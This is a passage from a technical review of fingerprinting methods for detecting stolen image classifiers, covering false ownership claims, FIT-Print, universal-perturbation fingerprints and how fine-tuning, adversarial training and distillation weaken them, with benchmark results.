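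One of the schemes they attacked is a fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues. An honest owner looks for adversarial examples that fool the protected model and its copies but not independent models. The accuser ignores the last condition and trains a perturbation for each image to fool both the registered model and several helper models (ten for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet), with an l-infinity limit of 16.

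They considered several ways to set the threshold. The one they find most sensible averages the matching rates of known independent models and known copies. A stricter one uses the lowest matching rate of any known copy. The table shows the results for this fingerprint when the innocent model shared neither architecture nor training images with the accuser's model.

| Innocent model | Averaged threshold | Strict threshold | Matching rate under attack |
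|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 30.0% | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 28.5% | 36.0% | 68.4% |

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service whose functions include recognising facial features. The accuser knew nothing about its architecture or training data, and used only two helper models alongside a network trained on CelebA, a public collection of faces. A separate test suggested that Amazon had not trained its model on CelebA.

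In all, they attacked four watermarks and two fingerprints, and every claim passed the averaged threshold. The strict threshold stopped the claims against one watermark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against another in one of the CIFAR-10 tests. However, a strict threshold makes it easier for a real thief to escape detection by modifying the copy.

The attack takes little compute. Making the 100 inputs took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics card, not counting the time to train the helper models. The accuser also doesn't need a highly accurate model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the averaged thresholds against a model with 86.3%.

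A developer can defend a model in advance with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the matching rate from 94.3% to 32.5% and accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The new matching rate is below the averaged threshold for the fingerprint but above the 29.0% threshold for one of the watermarks.

It seems better to put the burden on the judge, who can train several independent models and reject any test inputs that also match those. The judge could also generate the test inputs from the registered model when a dispute arises, so that the accuser can't choose them.

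These attacks used a separate perturbation for each image, so they don't show that the same accuser could defeat a fingerprint made from a universal perturbation. The accuser could start with methods such as X-Transfer, but if the test compares labels or scores, the accuser would also have to make independent models produce similar ones.

### FIT-Print's fixed target

Shao and colleagues took the opposite approach to producing false claims, with the unusually easy images mentioned earlier. They made these images by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the registered model's error, and used them against fingerprints that measure the distance between two models' outputs.

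They tested the attack on three such fingerprints, using classifiers of flowers and dog breeds. For ModelDiff on dog breeds, the average distance between the registered model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. For Zest, another of the fingerprints, the average distance to independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' 0.095. So the attack weakened the fingerprints, though it didn't always make independent models look closer than copies.

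Shao and colleagues blame this on developers being allowed to register whatever outputs their model produces. Their remedy, FIT-Print, requires the developer to specify a target in advance, such as a 256-bit logo made of 16 by 16 black and white squares. The developer then perturbs a set of test images until the protected model and several modified copies reproduce the target.

One version, FIT-ModelDiff, gets each bit by comparing the model's outputs for an image before and after the perturbation. The bit is +1 if the cosine similarity of the two outputs is at least 0.924, and −1 otherwise. Another version, FIT-LIME, covers parts of the image and estimates how each part affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each estimate gives one bit.

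If an unrelated model produced each bit by a coin toss, it would get about 128 of the 256 wrong. The verifier accepts a claim if at most 31.6% of the bits are wrong, which means 80 or fewer. The chance of coin tosses meeting that threshold is about one in a billion.

A real model's bits aren't random like coin tosses, though. With FIT-ModelDiff, a model that barely reacts to the perturbations returns +1 for nearly every bit. A dishonest developer could match that output by registering a target made up almost entirely of +1s, so the verifier would also need a rule against such targets.

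In the experiments, both versions, FIT-ModelDiff and FIT-LIME, recognised all 48 copies, including models produced by pruning, extraction and transfer to a new task, and raised no false alarms in 144 tests of independent models. On the same independent models, IPGuard raised false alarms in 30.6% of tests and ModelDiff in 4.0%. With access to labels only, the two FIT versions still made no mistakes, although that test left out models transferred to a new task. In that test, independent models averaged 36.9% wrong bits with FIT-ModelDiff and 39.9% with FIT-LIME, not far above the limit of 31.6%.

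The independent models were derived from source models that differed from the protected one in architecture, training data or both. Cao and colleagues had set a harder test by retraining the protected architecture on the same data with new starting weights.

Shao and colleagues also tested a dishonest developer who optimises the test images on independent helper models, much as Liu, Zhang and colleagues had done. The share of wrong bits on other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the limit. This encouraging result agrees with the finding that chosen labels transfer less easily than arbitrary errors. But the helper models were ImageNet networks and modified versions of them, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues had used helpers trained on the same kind of data as the model under attack. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that FIT-Print resists false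 claims.

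## Using a universal perturbation as a fingerprint

A copy made by model extraction is trained on the protected model's outputs, so its decision boundary is similar to the original's but not identical. To compare the boundaries, Peng and colleagues mixed pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions until the protected model's two highest scores differed by less than a millionth, which places the mixture on that model's boundary. When extracted copies were given the same mixtures, their two highest scores differed clearly from each other, so their boundaries did not pass through those points. A fingerprint made of single points on the boundary may therefore not survive extraction.

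Peng and colleagues looked instead for a property of the boundary as a whole, and claim that a network's boundary "can be uniquely characterized by its Universal Adversarial Perturbations". This is too strong if taken literally, because two boundaries can allow the same universal perturbations and still differ in regions far from any natural image. Fingerprinting requires only that a perturbation computed on the protected model affect copies of that model much as it affects the original, and affect independent models differently.

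### The subspace test

Peng and colleagues tested their claim on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They computed as many universal perturbations for each model as an image has pixels, which is 784. A singular value decomposition gave the directions that the protected model's perturbations favour. Along each direction they added up the squared components of a model's perturbations, and then compared the totals with those of the protected model:

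$$\text{Inconsistency} = \sum_{m}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_i\cdot u_m)^2-\sum_{i}(p_i\cdot u_m)^2\Big)^2$$

Here u_m are the directions, p_i are the protected model's perturbations, and s_i are the other model's. Extracted copies had about a third of the inconsistency of independent models. Along the five strongest directions, the copies' totals were close to the protected model's, while the independent models' totals were only loosely similar to it.

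The outer square exaggerates the difference between a copy and an independent model. Suppose the protected model's totals along two directions are 90 and 10, a copy's are 80 and 20, and an independent model's are 73 and 27. The copy's inconsistency is 10² + 10² = 200, and the independent model's is 17² + 17² = 578, almost three times as much, although its totals are only 1.7 times as far from the protected model's.

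The test also doesn't show that the models have separate subspaces. The 784 perturbations spanned all 784 dimensions, so any vector lies in their span, and the models differ only in how strongly their perturbations favour certain directions. Separate training runs on similar data can produce similar boundaries, which weakens Peng and colleagues' argument that independent models have independent subspaces because their boundaries come from separate runs. The test therefore supports only a difference of degree between two groups of models on one easy dataset.

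### What the owner records

An owner can't run this test on a suspect service without its weights, so the fingerprint uses a single perturbation v, computed on the protected model. The fingerprint is not v itself but the list of class scores that a model f returns for n images with and without v:

$$F(f,v) = [\,f(x_1),\ f(x_1+v),\ \ldots,\ f(x_n),\ f(x_n+v)\,]$$

The full procedure in Peng and colleagues runs as follows:

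1. Compute a universal perturbation v on the protected model.
2. Sort the protected model's training images into 100 clusters with K-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. The points are the images as the network's last layer represents them.
3. Pick one image from each cluster.
4. Send each image to the suspect twice, once as it is and once with v added, and record the scores.
5. Feed the scores into an encoder, a neural network that turns them into a new list of numbers.
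6. Do the same with the protected model's scores, and compute the cosine similarity between the two encoded lists.
7. Repeat with other images from the same clusters to get 20 fingerprints, and use a t-test to decide whether the suspect's similarities are higher than those of known independent models.

The clustering spreads the images across many classes and, ideally, across many of the classes that v pushes them towards. The second aim is hard to achieve because a universal perturbation tends to push most images towards a few dominant labels.

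For one image and three classes, the scores might look like this:

| Model | Cat, fox, dog without v | Cat, fox, dog with v |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
| Derived | 0.72, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 |
| Independent | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 |

All three models change their label, but the independent model switches to "fox" and the other two to "dog". When the lists of six numbers are compared directly, the derived model has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the protected model, and the independent model has 0.75. The independent model's similarity is still high because any competent model recognises the unchanged cat, and the unchanged images make up half of the fingerprint. The encoder is meant to widen the gap between the two similarities.

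One fingerprint takes 200 queries, so 20 fingerprints take 4,000. Cao and colleagues needed only 100 queries for IPGuard, their fingerprint made of inputs near the boundary. Godinot and colleagues recommend keeping the number of queries small, mainly to avoid triggering the suspect's defences. The images don't have to come from the owner's training data. Peng and colleagues note that an owner worried about revealing private data can collect other images of the same kind.

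### Training the encoder

The encoder learns from examples, so the owner first has to make copies of the protected model and train some independent models. Peng and colleagues used five of each. These are fairly few models, as the fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues can require up to 30. To get more training examples from these networks, Peng and colleagues made 200 versions of each fingerprint by choosing different images from the clusters.

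The training method is contrastive learning, which pulls together the encoded fingerprints of models with the same label and pushes apart the others. The protected model and its copies share one label, and all independent models share the other. The encoder minimises

$$L = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|\Psi(i)|}\sum_{\mu\in\Psi(i)}\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_\mu)/\tau}}{\sum_{\nu\ne i}e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_\nu)/\tau}}$$

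where z_i is an encoded fingerprint, Ψ(i) is the set of other fingerprints in the batch with the same label, and sim is the cosine similarity. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

For example, a batch might contain two derived and two independent fingerprints, with τ = 0.5. If all the similarities are equal, the fraction is 1/3 and each fingerprint adds 1.10 to the loss. If the derived fingerprints have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the independent ones, each derived fingerprint's fraction rises to 0.71 and the amount it adds to the loss falls to 0.34.

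### Results on extracted copies

Peng and colleagues ran the method on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained the protected model on half of the training images, and the independent models on equally large samples that overlapped with that half. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the protected model was a ResNet-18. They made ten copies and ten independent models in each of four other architectures (ResNet-34, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121), so each of these two datasets had 81 models. FashionMNIST had 241, because they also varied the training algorithm. They tested the encoder on all the models they had not used to train it.

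The table gives the range of average similarities to the protected model across the groups of models, and the AUC for this method and for IPGuard.

| Dataset | Derived models | Independent models | AUC | AUC of IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

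Individual fingerprints vary more than these averages. On CIFAR-10, every fingerprint from a derived model had a similarity above 0.8, while about 20% of those from independent models were above 0.4. The gap between derived and independent models is smallest on Tiny-ImageNet, probably because extraction worked less well there. The protected model was 47.7% accurate, and the copies averaged 35% to 44%, depending on the architecture.

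Copies don't have to be very good for the method to detect them, though. Peng and colleagues stopped some extractions early and grouped the copies by how much of the protected model's performance they recovered. At a recovery rate of 0.78, the lowest they tried, the average similarity was still 0.88.

### What the t-test can establish

With 20 fingerprints per test and a significance level of 0.05, the t-test identified all the derived models. The average p-value was at most about one in a billion, which is the basis for the paper's claim of more than 99.99% confidence. For independent models, the averages ranged from 0.16 to 1.0. Individual tests could have fallen below 0.05 even where the average was 0.16, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

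The test's null hypothesis, that the suspect's mean similarity is lower than that of the reference models, is also a problem. An independent model that happens to resemble the protected one slightly more than the references do can be flagged as a copy, and using more fingerprints makes this more likely.

The CIFAR-10 results show how easily an owner could accuse an innocent developer. Independent VGG networks had an average similarity of 0.195 with a standard deviation of 0.092, and independent GoogLeNets had an average of 0.298 with a standard deviation of 0.168. If an owner used 20 VGG fingerprints as the reference and tested 20 from a GoogLeNet with these averages and spreads, the p-value would be about 0.01, and the owner would wrongly accuse the GoogLeNet's developer. In the actual experiment the GoogLeNets passed, with an average p-value of 0.69, so the verdict depends on the choice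 of reference models. A fixed threshold looks safer, since 0.5 would have separated all the group averages in the table.

Peng and colleagues accept that false positives remain possible and suggest confirming a match with other evidence.

### Is IPGuard a fair comparison?

The difference in AUC is large, but the two methods use different information. IPGuard uses only labels and needs no other models, while the universal fingerprint uses full lists of scores, many more queries and an encoder trained on ten other networks.

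The choice of derived models matters too. All the copies in the main experiment came from extraction, whereas Cao and colleagues had designed IPGuard for fine-tuned, retrained and compressed copies. Godinot and colleagues later tested IPGuard on both types at a false positive rate below 5%. It detected every fine-tuned copy, but only 64% of copies extracted from class probabilities, 12% of those extracted from labels, and 2% of those whose extraction also used adversarial inputs.

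A much simpler method did better on these hard cases. Godinot and colleagues send the suspect model natural images that the protected model misclassifies, and check whether it makes the same mistakes. This method identified 78%, 46% and 92% of the three kinds of extracted copies. They didn't include the universal fingerprint in that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the fingerprint's advantage over IPGuard would remain against a better baseline.

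The extraction method may also favour a fingerprint based on the boundary. Peng and colleagues followed the method in *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which trains copies partly on adversarial inputs near the protected model's boundary, labelled by that model. Copies trained only on ordinary photographs might reproduce the boundary less closely. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of only 0.72 to 0.84 for the universal fingerprint in tests where most of the derived models were modified copies instead of extracted ones.

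### How much of the separation comes from the encoder

Godinot and colleagues divide every fingerprint into three parts, which are the queries, the representation of the answers and the detection rule. They list the universal fingerprint under both adversarial queries and trained detectors. A high AUC could therefore come from a good perturbation, a good encoder or both.

Peng and colleagues plotted FashionMNIST fingerprints, before any encoding, with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. The protected model, the copies and the independent models formed three separate clusters, so the raw scores already contain enough information to tell copies from independent models. But the copies were also separate from the protected model, and distances between clusters on a t-SNE map don't reliably measure similarity, so we can't conclude from the map that the copies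 resemble the protected model more than the independent models do.

An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the fingerprints without knowing their labels, kept all three clusters apart. Only the contrastive encoder merged the copies with the protected model, because its training labels put them in the same class. Peng and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning is vital to their nearly perfect detection rate. Similarities such as 0.99 and 0.05 therefore largely reflect the encoder's training and don't measure how alike two boundaries are.

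The encoder may therefore be detecting extraction in general. The copies learned from another network's outputs and from synthetic inputs, while the independent models learned from correctly labelled photographs. That difference could affect the scores regardless of which model was protected.

A supplementary experiment by Peng and colleagues counts against this. They reused an encoder trained for one protected model on a second, independent one, with a new perturbation, ten new copies and ten new independent models. The copies had an average similarity of 0.85 to the second model, and the independent models 0.33. An encoder that merely recognised extraction should have grouped the second model with the independent models, because it had also learned from ordinary data. The encoder seems to have learned something more useful, perhaps how a network responds to a perturbation made for it or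 for the model it copied.

A more direct check would test copies extracted from an unrelated model. These are independent of the protected model but were made by the same extraction process, so a high similarity would reveal the problem. The published experiments don't include any.

They also leave out the hardest independent models. No independent model in the main experiment had the protected model's architecture, whereas Cao and colleagues retrained their protected model's architecture 50 times on the same data. On FashionMNIST, Peng and colleagues trained 20 independent models with 0% to 90% overlap in training images, and the similarities stayed around 0.1 or below. ResNet-34, a close relative of the protected ResNet-18, had the lowest average similarity among the independent CIFAR-10 models. These results are reassuring, but they don't replace a test with the same architecture.

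Finally, ten models are a small sample from which to learn how copies differ from independent models in general. Yang and colleagues describe this risk for MetaV, which trains its test inputs and a neural network verifier together. With few training models, the verifier can overfit to them and fail on new ones. The 200 versions of each fingerprint don't remove the risk, because they add images but no models. The universal fingerprint has less to fit than MetaV, since v stays fixed while the encoder trains. On CIFAR-10, the encoder still worked on architectures that were not in its training set.

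### Universal and per-image perturbations

Peng and colleagues tested what the universal perturbation contributes by replacing it with a separate DeepFool perturbation for each image. Similarities were then less concentrated near 1 for derived models and near 0 for independent models. Both versions of the fingerprint contain the same scores for the unchanged images, so the difference should come from the perturbed ones. The contrast between the two versions was stronger without an encoder, and the per-image fingerprints of all three kinds of model were mixed together on the t-SNE map for FashionMNIST.

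Peng and colleagues' explanation is that extraction can easily shift the boundary near one image, but is less likely to change the features of the boundary that many images share. This fits the results, but they gave the per-image perturbations roughly the same norm as the universal perturbation, rather than the minimum norm. On large networks, that is many times the distance to the boundary. The experiment therefore compares directions at a similar size and doesn't test inputs just across the boundary.

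It also lacks a baseline without adversarial perturbation. Training an encoder on the unchanged images alone, or on images with random noise of the same size, would show how much the separation depends on v. Naturally misclassified images did well in tests by Godinot and colleagues, which suggests that even unperturbed images can reveal a good deal about a model.

Two other experiments tested how much information the owner needs. In the first, the gap between derived and independent models grew with the number of images per fingerprint and levelled off at about 70. In the second, the gap remained when the suspect model returned only its highest class score. It grew as more scores were returned, up to three, which together made up 99.96% of the total probability. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that labels alone are enough, but the highest score includes a confidence value, which a service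 that returns only labels would withhold.

### Which algorithm computed the perturbation

Peng and colleagues define a universal perturbation with an l2 limit and cite the original paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They report that their perturbation had a success rate above 80%, but don't name the algorithm that produced it. DeepFool appears only in the per-image comparison and in a later test with adversarial training. Their results therefore support using universal perturbations as fingerprints, but aren't evidence for minimum-distance search in particular.

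How well a perturbation works as a fingerprint could depend on the algorithm that produced it. Perturbations from the original algorithm had the lowest transfer rates in the comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, so they might make better fingerprints than their fooling rate suggests. Testing this would require repeating the whole experiment with perturbations from several algorithms.

The method takes much longer to set up than IPGuard, whichever algorithm an owner chooses. According to *IrisFP*, generating the universal fingerprint took 4 hours and 40 minutes for a ResNet-18 and 7 hours and 30 minutes for a vision transformer, compared with 59 seconds and 81 seconds for IPGuard. Reusing an encoder across protected models would save some of that time, but would leave the narrower gap between 0.85 and 0.33.

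## What fine-tuning, pruning and other changes do to the fingerprint

A thief can alter a stolen model before offering it to clients, so the owner may have to test a network whose weights differ from the protected model's. The owner's stored perturbation may no longer change the altered model's labels, or it may change them to different classes than before. Either way, a new search on the altered model may find another perturbation that works. Experiments on modified networks often measure only one of these three outcomes.

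A fingerprint works only if the altered model's responses still match the protected model's, which a high fooling rate doesn't guarantee. If the protected model labels 60 perturbed images "dog" and the altered model labels them all "fox", the perturbation fools the altered model every time, but none of the new labels match. A fooling rate near zero does rule out a match on the new labels, because the altered model still gives the images their old ones. The owner tests with the stored perturbation, so it doesn't matter whether a new one exists.

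### Training a network to resist universal perturbations

The fine-tuning experiment on VGG-F shows that an attacker can find new universal perturbations after fine-tuning, but not that the old ones still work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed new perturbations after each round of fine-tuning. The fooling rate of these perturbations was 76.2% after the first round and 80.0% after the second, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. Each round lasted five epochs, or passes over the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of being altered with one of ten precomputed perturbations, scaled to the smallest size that changed the image's label.

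The paper doesn't report how often the ten old perturbations fooled the fine-tuned network. Their fooling rates could have dropped close to zero, since the network had just trained on those perturbations. The 76.2% fooling rate is for a new perturbation, found by a search that could adapt to the changed network. A stored perturbation can't adapt, so this result is little evidence of how well a fingerprint would survive fine-tuning.

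Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, come closer to testing what happens to an old perturbation. They study targeted perturbations, which push images towards one class of the attacker's choice. To see how these work inside a network, they convert the outputs of a layer into probabilities p_k, one for each unit, and compute the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

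The entropy is high when many units share the activity and low when a few dominate. For four units, it is 1.39 when all are equally active and 0.17 when one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Adding a universal perturbation barely affected the entropy of the early layers but clearly lowered that of the deep layers, bringing it close to the value for the perturbation alone. This fits the earlier finding that VGG-16 responded mainly to the perturbation, with the photograph acting as noise.

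Their repair method, Democratic Training, changes the pixels of ordinary images within a size limit to lower the entropy of a late layer. It then fine-tunes the network to give both versions of each image the correct label:

$$L = \alpha\, L(x_{\text{low}}) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x)$$

Here x is the ordinary image, x_low is its low-entropy version, and α sets the balance between them. The method doesn't need universal perturbations, and it uses at most 5% of the training images. It took 19 minutes per network on average.

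Sun and colleagues tested the repair on seven networks, with eight perturbations for each. The share of images pushed into the chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. They describe computing the perturbations before repairing the networks, which suggests they tested the old perturbations on the repaired networks. With perturbations from four other attacks, the share pushed into the chosen class fell to between 0.9% and 2.9%.

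The repair was less complete than the 2.8% suggests, because a perturbed image can get a wrong label other than the chosen class. The repaired VGG-19 labelled about 66% of clean images correctly but only 43% of perturbed ones, so the perturbations still changed at least 23% of its labels on average. By the same calculation, they changed at least 9% of the repaired ResNet-50's labels.

The next table compares Democratic Training with other ways of training a network to resist perturbations. The results for Democratic Training are averaged over seven networks, and those for the other methods over six.

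| Training method | Images pushed into the chosen class | Accuracy on perturbed images | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten known universal perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | none |
| Adversarial training, attacker's chosen class known | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| Adversarial training, any wrong class | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
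| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |

A thief with a copied model's weights could apply Democratic Training without knowing the owner's perturbation. How this would affect the fingerprint is uncertain, because the owner's perturbation has no chosen target class. But even untargeted universal perturbations push most images towards a few dominant labels, so a substantial effect seems likely.

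The thief could also clean the incoming images without changing the weights. Sun and colleagues tested DensePure, which removes noise from each image several times and takes a majority vote on the label. With DensePure, the model assigned only 1.0% of the perturbed images to the chosen class, but its accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 12.1 points and every query took longer.

### How a small shift in the boundary undoes a changed label

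The linear classifier used earlier to explain DeepFool shows how easily fine-tuning could spoil a fingerprint made of minimum perturbations. It has weights (3, 4) and constant b = −5, and gives the image (3, 4) a score of 20. With a 2% overshoot, DeepFool's perturbation moves the image to (0.552, 0.736), where the score is −0.4, so the label changes.

Now suppose that fine-tuning moves b from −5 to −4.5. The perturbed image's score rises to 0.1, which restores its old label. The clean image's score rises from 20 to 20.5, so its label stays the same. Moving the boundary by 0.1 was enough to undo the perturbation, which had carried the image only 0.08 past it. A thief could therefore remove the fingerprint by accident, without changing the labels of ordinary images.

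A universal perturbation is less fragile because it is much longer than the minimum perturbation for a typical image. For example, v = (−3.6, −4.8) has length 6 and lowers every image's score by 30. The table shows its effect on five images before and after the change in b.

| Clean score | Score with v | Score with v after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −25 | −24.5 |
| 12 | −18 | −17.5 |
| 20 | −10 | −9.5 |
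| 29.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 34 | 4 | 4.5 |

Before fine-tuning, v changes the labels of four images. Afterward it still changes three of those labels, but no longer changes the label of the image that had barely crossed the boundary. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation was about 15 to 40 times as long as the distance to the boundary, so it should push many images well past the boundary, even though it doesn't point straight at the boundary for each one.

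A test on many images can also identify a copy that has lost some matches. In the earlier example of 100 images, the protected model changed its label on 60, the fine-tuned copy reproduced 50 of the new labels, and the independent model reproduced nine. With a threshold of 30 matches, the owner would still recognise the copy if it lost another 20.

This protection fails if the modification weakens the network's response to v itself. Suppose training halves the effect of v in the linear example, so that v lowers each score by 15 instead of 30. With b still at −5, the five scores become −10, −3, 5, 14.8 and 19, and only two labels change. Adding more images to the test doesn't help, because the weaker response affects all of them. Democratic Training is designed to weaken the response in this way.

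In networks with many classes, a perturbed image can also land far from its original class but close to the boundary between two wrong ones, such as "fox" and "dog". A slight shift of that boundary can then change the label the network assigns, even though the perturbation fools the network as well as before.

### The first tests on modified copies

Peng and colleagues tested four kinds of modification on FashionMNIST, applying each to copies of the protected model made by model extraction. The modifications included fine-tuning for ten iterations on images from the test set, pruning between 20% and 60% of the network, and converting the weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers.

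After all three of these changes, the modified copies kept a similarity above 0.88 to the protected model. Independent models on this dataset had average similarities of 0.11 or less. Peng and colleagues suggest that the changes had little effect on the decision boundary.

The result is favourable, but the changes were fairly mild. The similarity also partly reflects the encoder's training, so the raw responses may have changed a good deal even where the similarity is high. For example, a similarity of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the responses stayed the same.

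Adversarial training weakened the fingerprint more. Peng and colleagues trained copies for up to 270 iterations, each with 128 new adversarial examples made by DeepFool, for a maximum of 34,560 examples. Beyond 120 iterations, the similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.89. After 270, the gap between copies and independent models had practically disappeared, but the copies' utility had dropped by 0.17. Peng and colleagues conclude that a thief must sacrifice some of the copy's utility to avoid detection.

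That choice may be easier than the experiment suggests. Training on DeepFool's examples makes a network resist small perturbations made for single images, which only indirectly weakens its response to a universal one. Democratic Training greatly reduced the effect of universal perturbations while lowering accuracy by about two points. The networks and datasets differ, so the two accuracy losses aren't directly comparable, but evasion probably doesn't require a loss as large as 0.17.

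### Two benchmarks with 240 models each

Two papers from 2026 compare the universal fingerprint with their own methods on many more modified copies. AnaFP, by Yang and colleagues, lengthens minimum perturbations by a calculated factor. IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, places test inputs near the point where the regions of many classes meet.

Yang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues used nearly the same benchmark design. For each protected model, each team made 120 derived models, 20 for each of six kinds of modification, and trained 120 independent models from scratch. For the independent image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), Yang and colleagues used ten architectures and Geng and colleagues used six. Both sets include ResNet-18, the architecture of the main protected models, whereas the main experiment by Peng and colleagues had no independent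 models with the protected architecture. Independent models that share the protected model's architecture are hard cases, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues give separate results for them.

The table gives the universal fingerprint's AUC in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The protected model was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a simpler network without convolutions on MNIST.

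| Modification | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, without retraining | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.981 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.969 |
| Adding noise to the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.968 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.976 |
| Adversarial training | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.931 |
| Knowledge distillation | 0.679 | 0.598 | 0.635 |
| All six kinds together | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 |

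The overall AUC depends on the mix of modifications. Each kind makes up a sixth of the derived models, so the overall figure should be close to the average of the six rows above it, which is 0.846 for CIFAR-10. Without the distilled copies, the average would rise to 0.879. A benchmark with a larger share of distilled copies would give the same fingerprint a lower AUC.

All seven methods in the comparison scored at least 0.999 for pruning on CIFAR-10, so this fingerprint's perfect score is little evidence that it withstands pruning better than the others. Yang and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the weights. A network that loses 90% of its weights without retraining may no longer work well enough to be worth stealing, but neither paper reports the accuracy of the modified copies. The result also doesn't extend to every architecture, since Geng and colleagues report an AUC of only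 0.705 after pruning a vision transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

Fine-tuning was much harsher here than in the test by Peng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 it lasted 200 epochs, with a third of the epochs and a tenth of the starting learning rate used in the protected model's original training. An AUC of 0.868 means that when an independent model is paired with a fine-tuned copy, the independent model matches the fingerprint better in about 13% of pairs. Adding noise or pruning before fine-tuning made almost no difference, so fine-tuning itself seems to weaken the fingerprint.

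Distillation defeats the fingerprint most often. At the threshold that Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the test flagged 73% of the distilled copies but also 30% of the independent models, so a positive result is weak evidence of theft. Pruning the copy before distilling it lowered the AUC further, from 0.679 to 0.625. The other methods also performed poorly on plain distillation, with AUCs between 0.554 and 0.756.

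### Why adversarial training gives such different results

Geng and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.732 on CIFAR-10 with a protected ResNet-18, well below the 0.850 in the other benchmark, which uses the same dataset and architecture. Much of the difference comes from adversarial training. The table shows their AUCs for the universal fingerprint on adversarially trained copies.

| Protected model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
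|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.346 | 0.677 | 0.716 | 0.946 | 0.411 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.412 | 0.723 | 0.735 | 0.544 | 0.633 |

Yang and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.783 for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, which is 0.437 higher. Adversarially trained copies make up a sixth of the derived models, so this gap would account for about 0.07 of the 0.12 difference between the overall AUCs.

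Three of the ten values are below 0.5, which means that in those cases the adversarially trained copies usually matched the fingerprint less well than independent models did. This can happen if the training makes a copy largely insensitive to the perturbation. The copy then gives perturbed inputs their original labels, while the perturbation still changes the outputs of some independent models, occasionally to the recorded label by chance. If this explanation is right, Democratic Training could have the same effect.

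Geng and colleagues made their adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. Yang and colleagues say only that they mixed adversarial and ordinary images. The attack, its strength and the length of training all affect how far the boundary moves, so a single AUC for "adversarial training" is hard to interpret without these details.

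### Missed copies and false alarms

A low AUC can mean that derived models match too rarely (poor stability) or that independent models match too often (poor uniqueness). Geng and colleagues measured the two separately. For uniqueness, they set the threshold to miss 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of derived models and measured the share of independent models correctly rejected. For stability, they set it to falsely flag the same percentages of independent models and measured the share of derived models correctly identified.

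By these measures, the universal fingerprint's uniqueness was fairly steady, but its stability was weaker, especially on Fashion-MNIST. An owner who tolerates few false accusations would therefore miss many modified copies.

The two measures don't separate the properties cleanly, though, because each depends on both groups of models. Suppose adversarial training destroys the match for 20 of the 120 derived models. A threshold that misses at most 5% of the 120 must be low enough to catch most of those 20, so it will also flag many independent models. The fingerprint then appears to lack uniqueness, when the actual problem is that it didn't survive adversarial training. Geng and colleagues also call the fingerprint's uniqueness weak when discussing its ROC curve on Fashion-MNIST, which makes their more favourable verdict less certain.

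### Why the new scores are so far from 1.0

Peng and colleagues had reported AUCs of at least 0.98. Their copies came from extraction, while most of those in the new benchmarks are modified versions of the protected network. This difference can't fully explain the lower scores, because a fine-tuned copy starts from the protected model's own weights, and one would expect it to be easier to recognise than an extracted copy, which is trained from scratch.

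Extraction and distillation both train a new network on the protected model's outputs, but on CIFAR-10 the fingerprint detected extracted copies with an AUC of 1.0 and distilled ones with an AUC of 0.679. The extracted copies were trained partly on adversarial inputs, whereas ordinary distillation uses only natural images, so a distilled network may never learn how the protected model responds to perturbed images. This supports the earlier suspicion that the choice of extraction method favoured the fingerprint.

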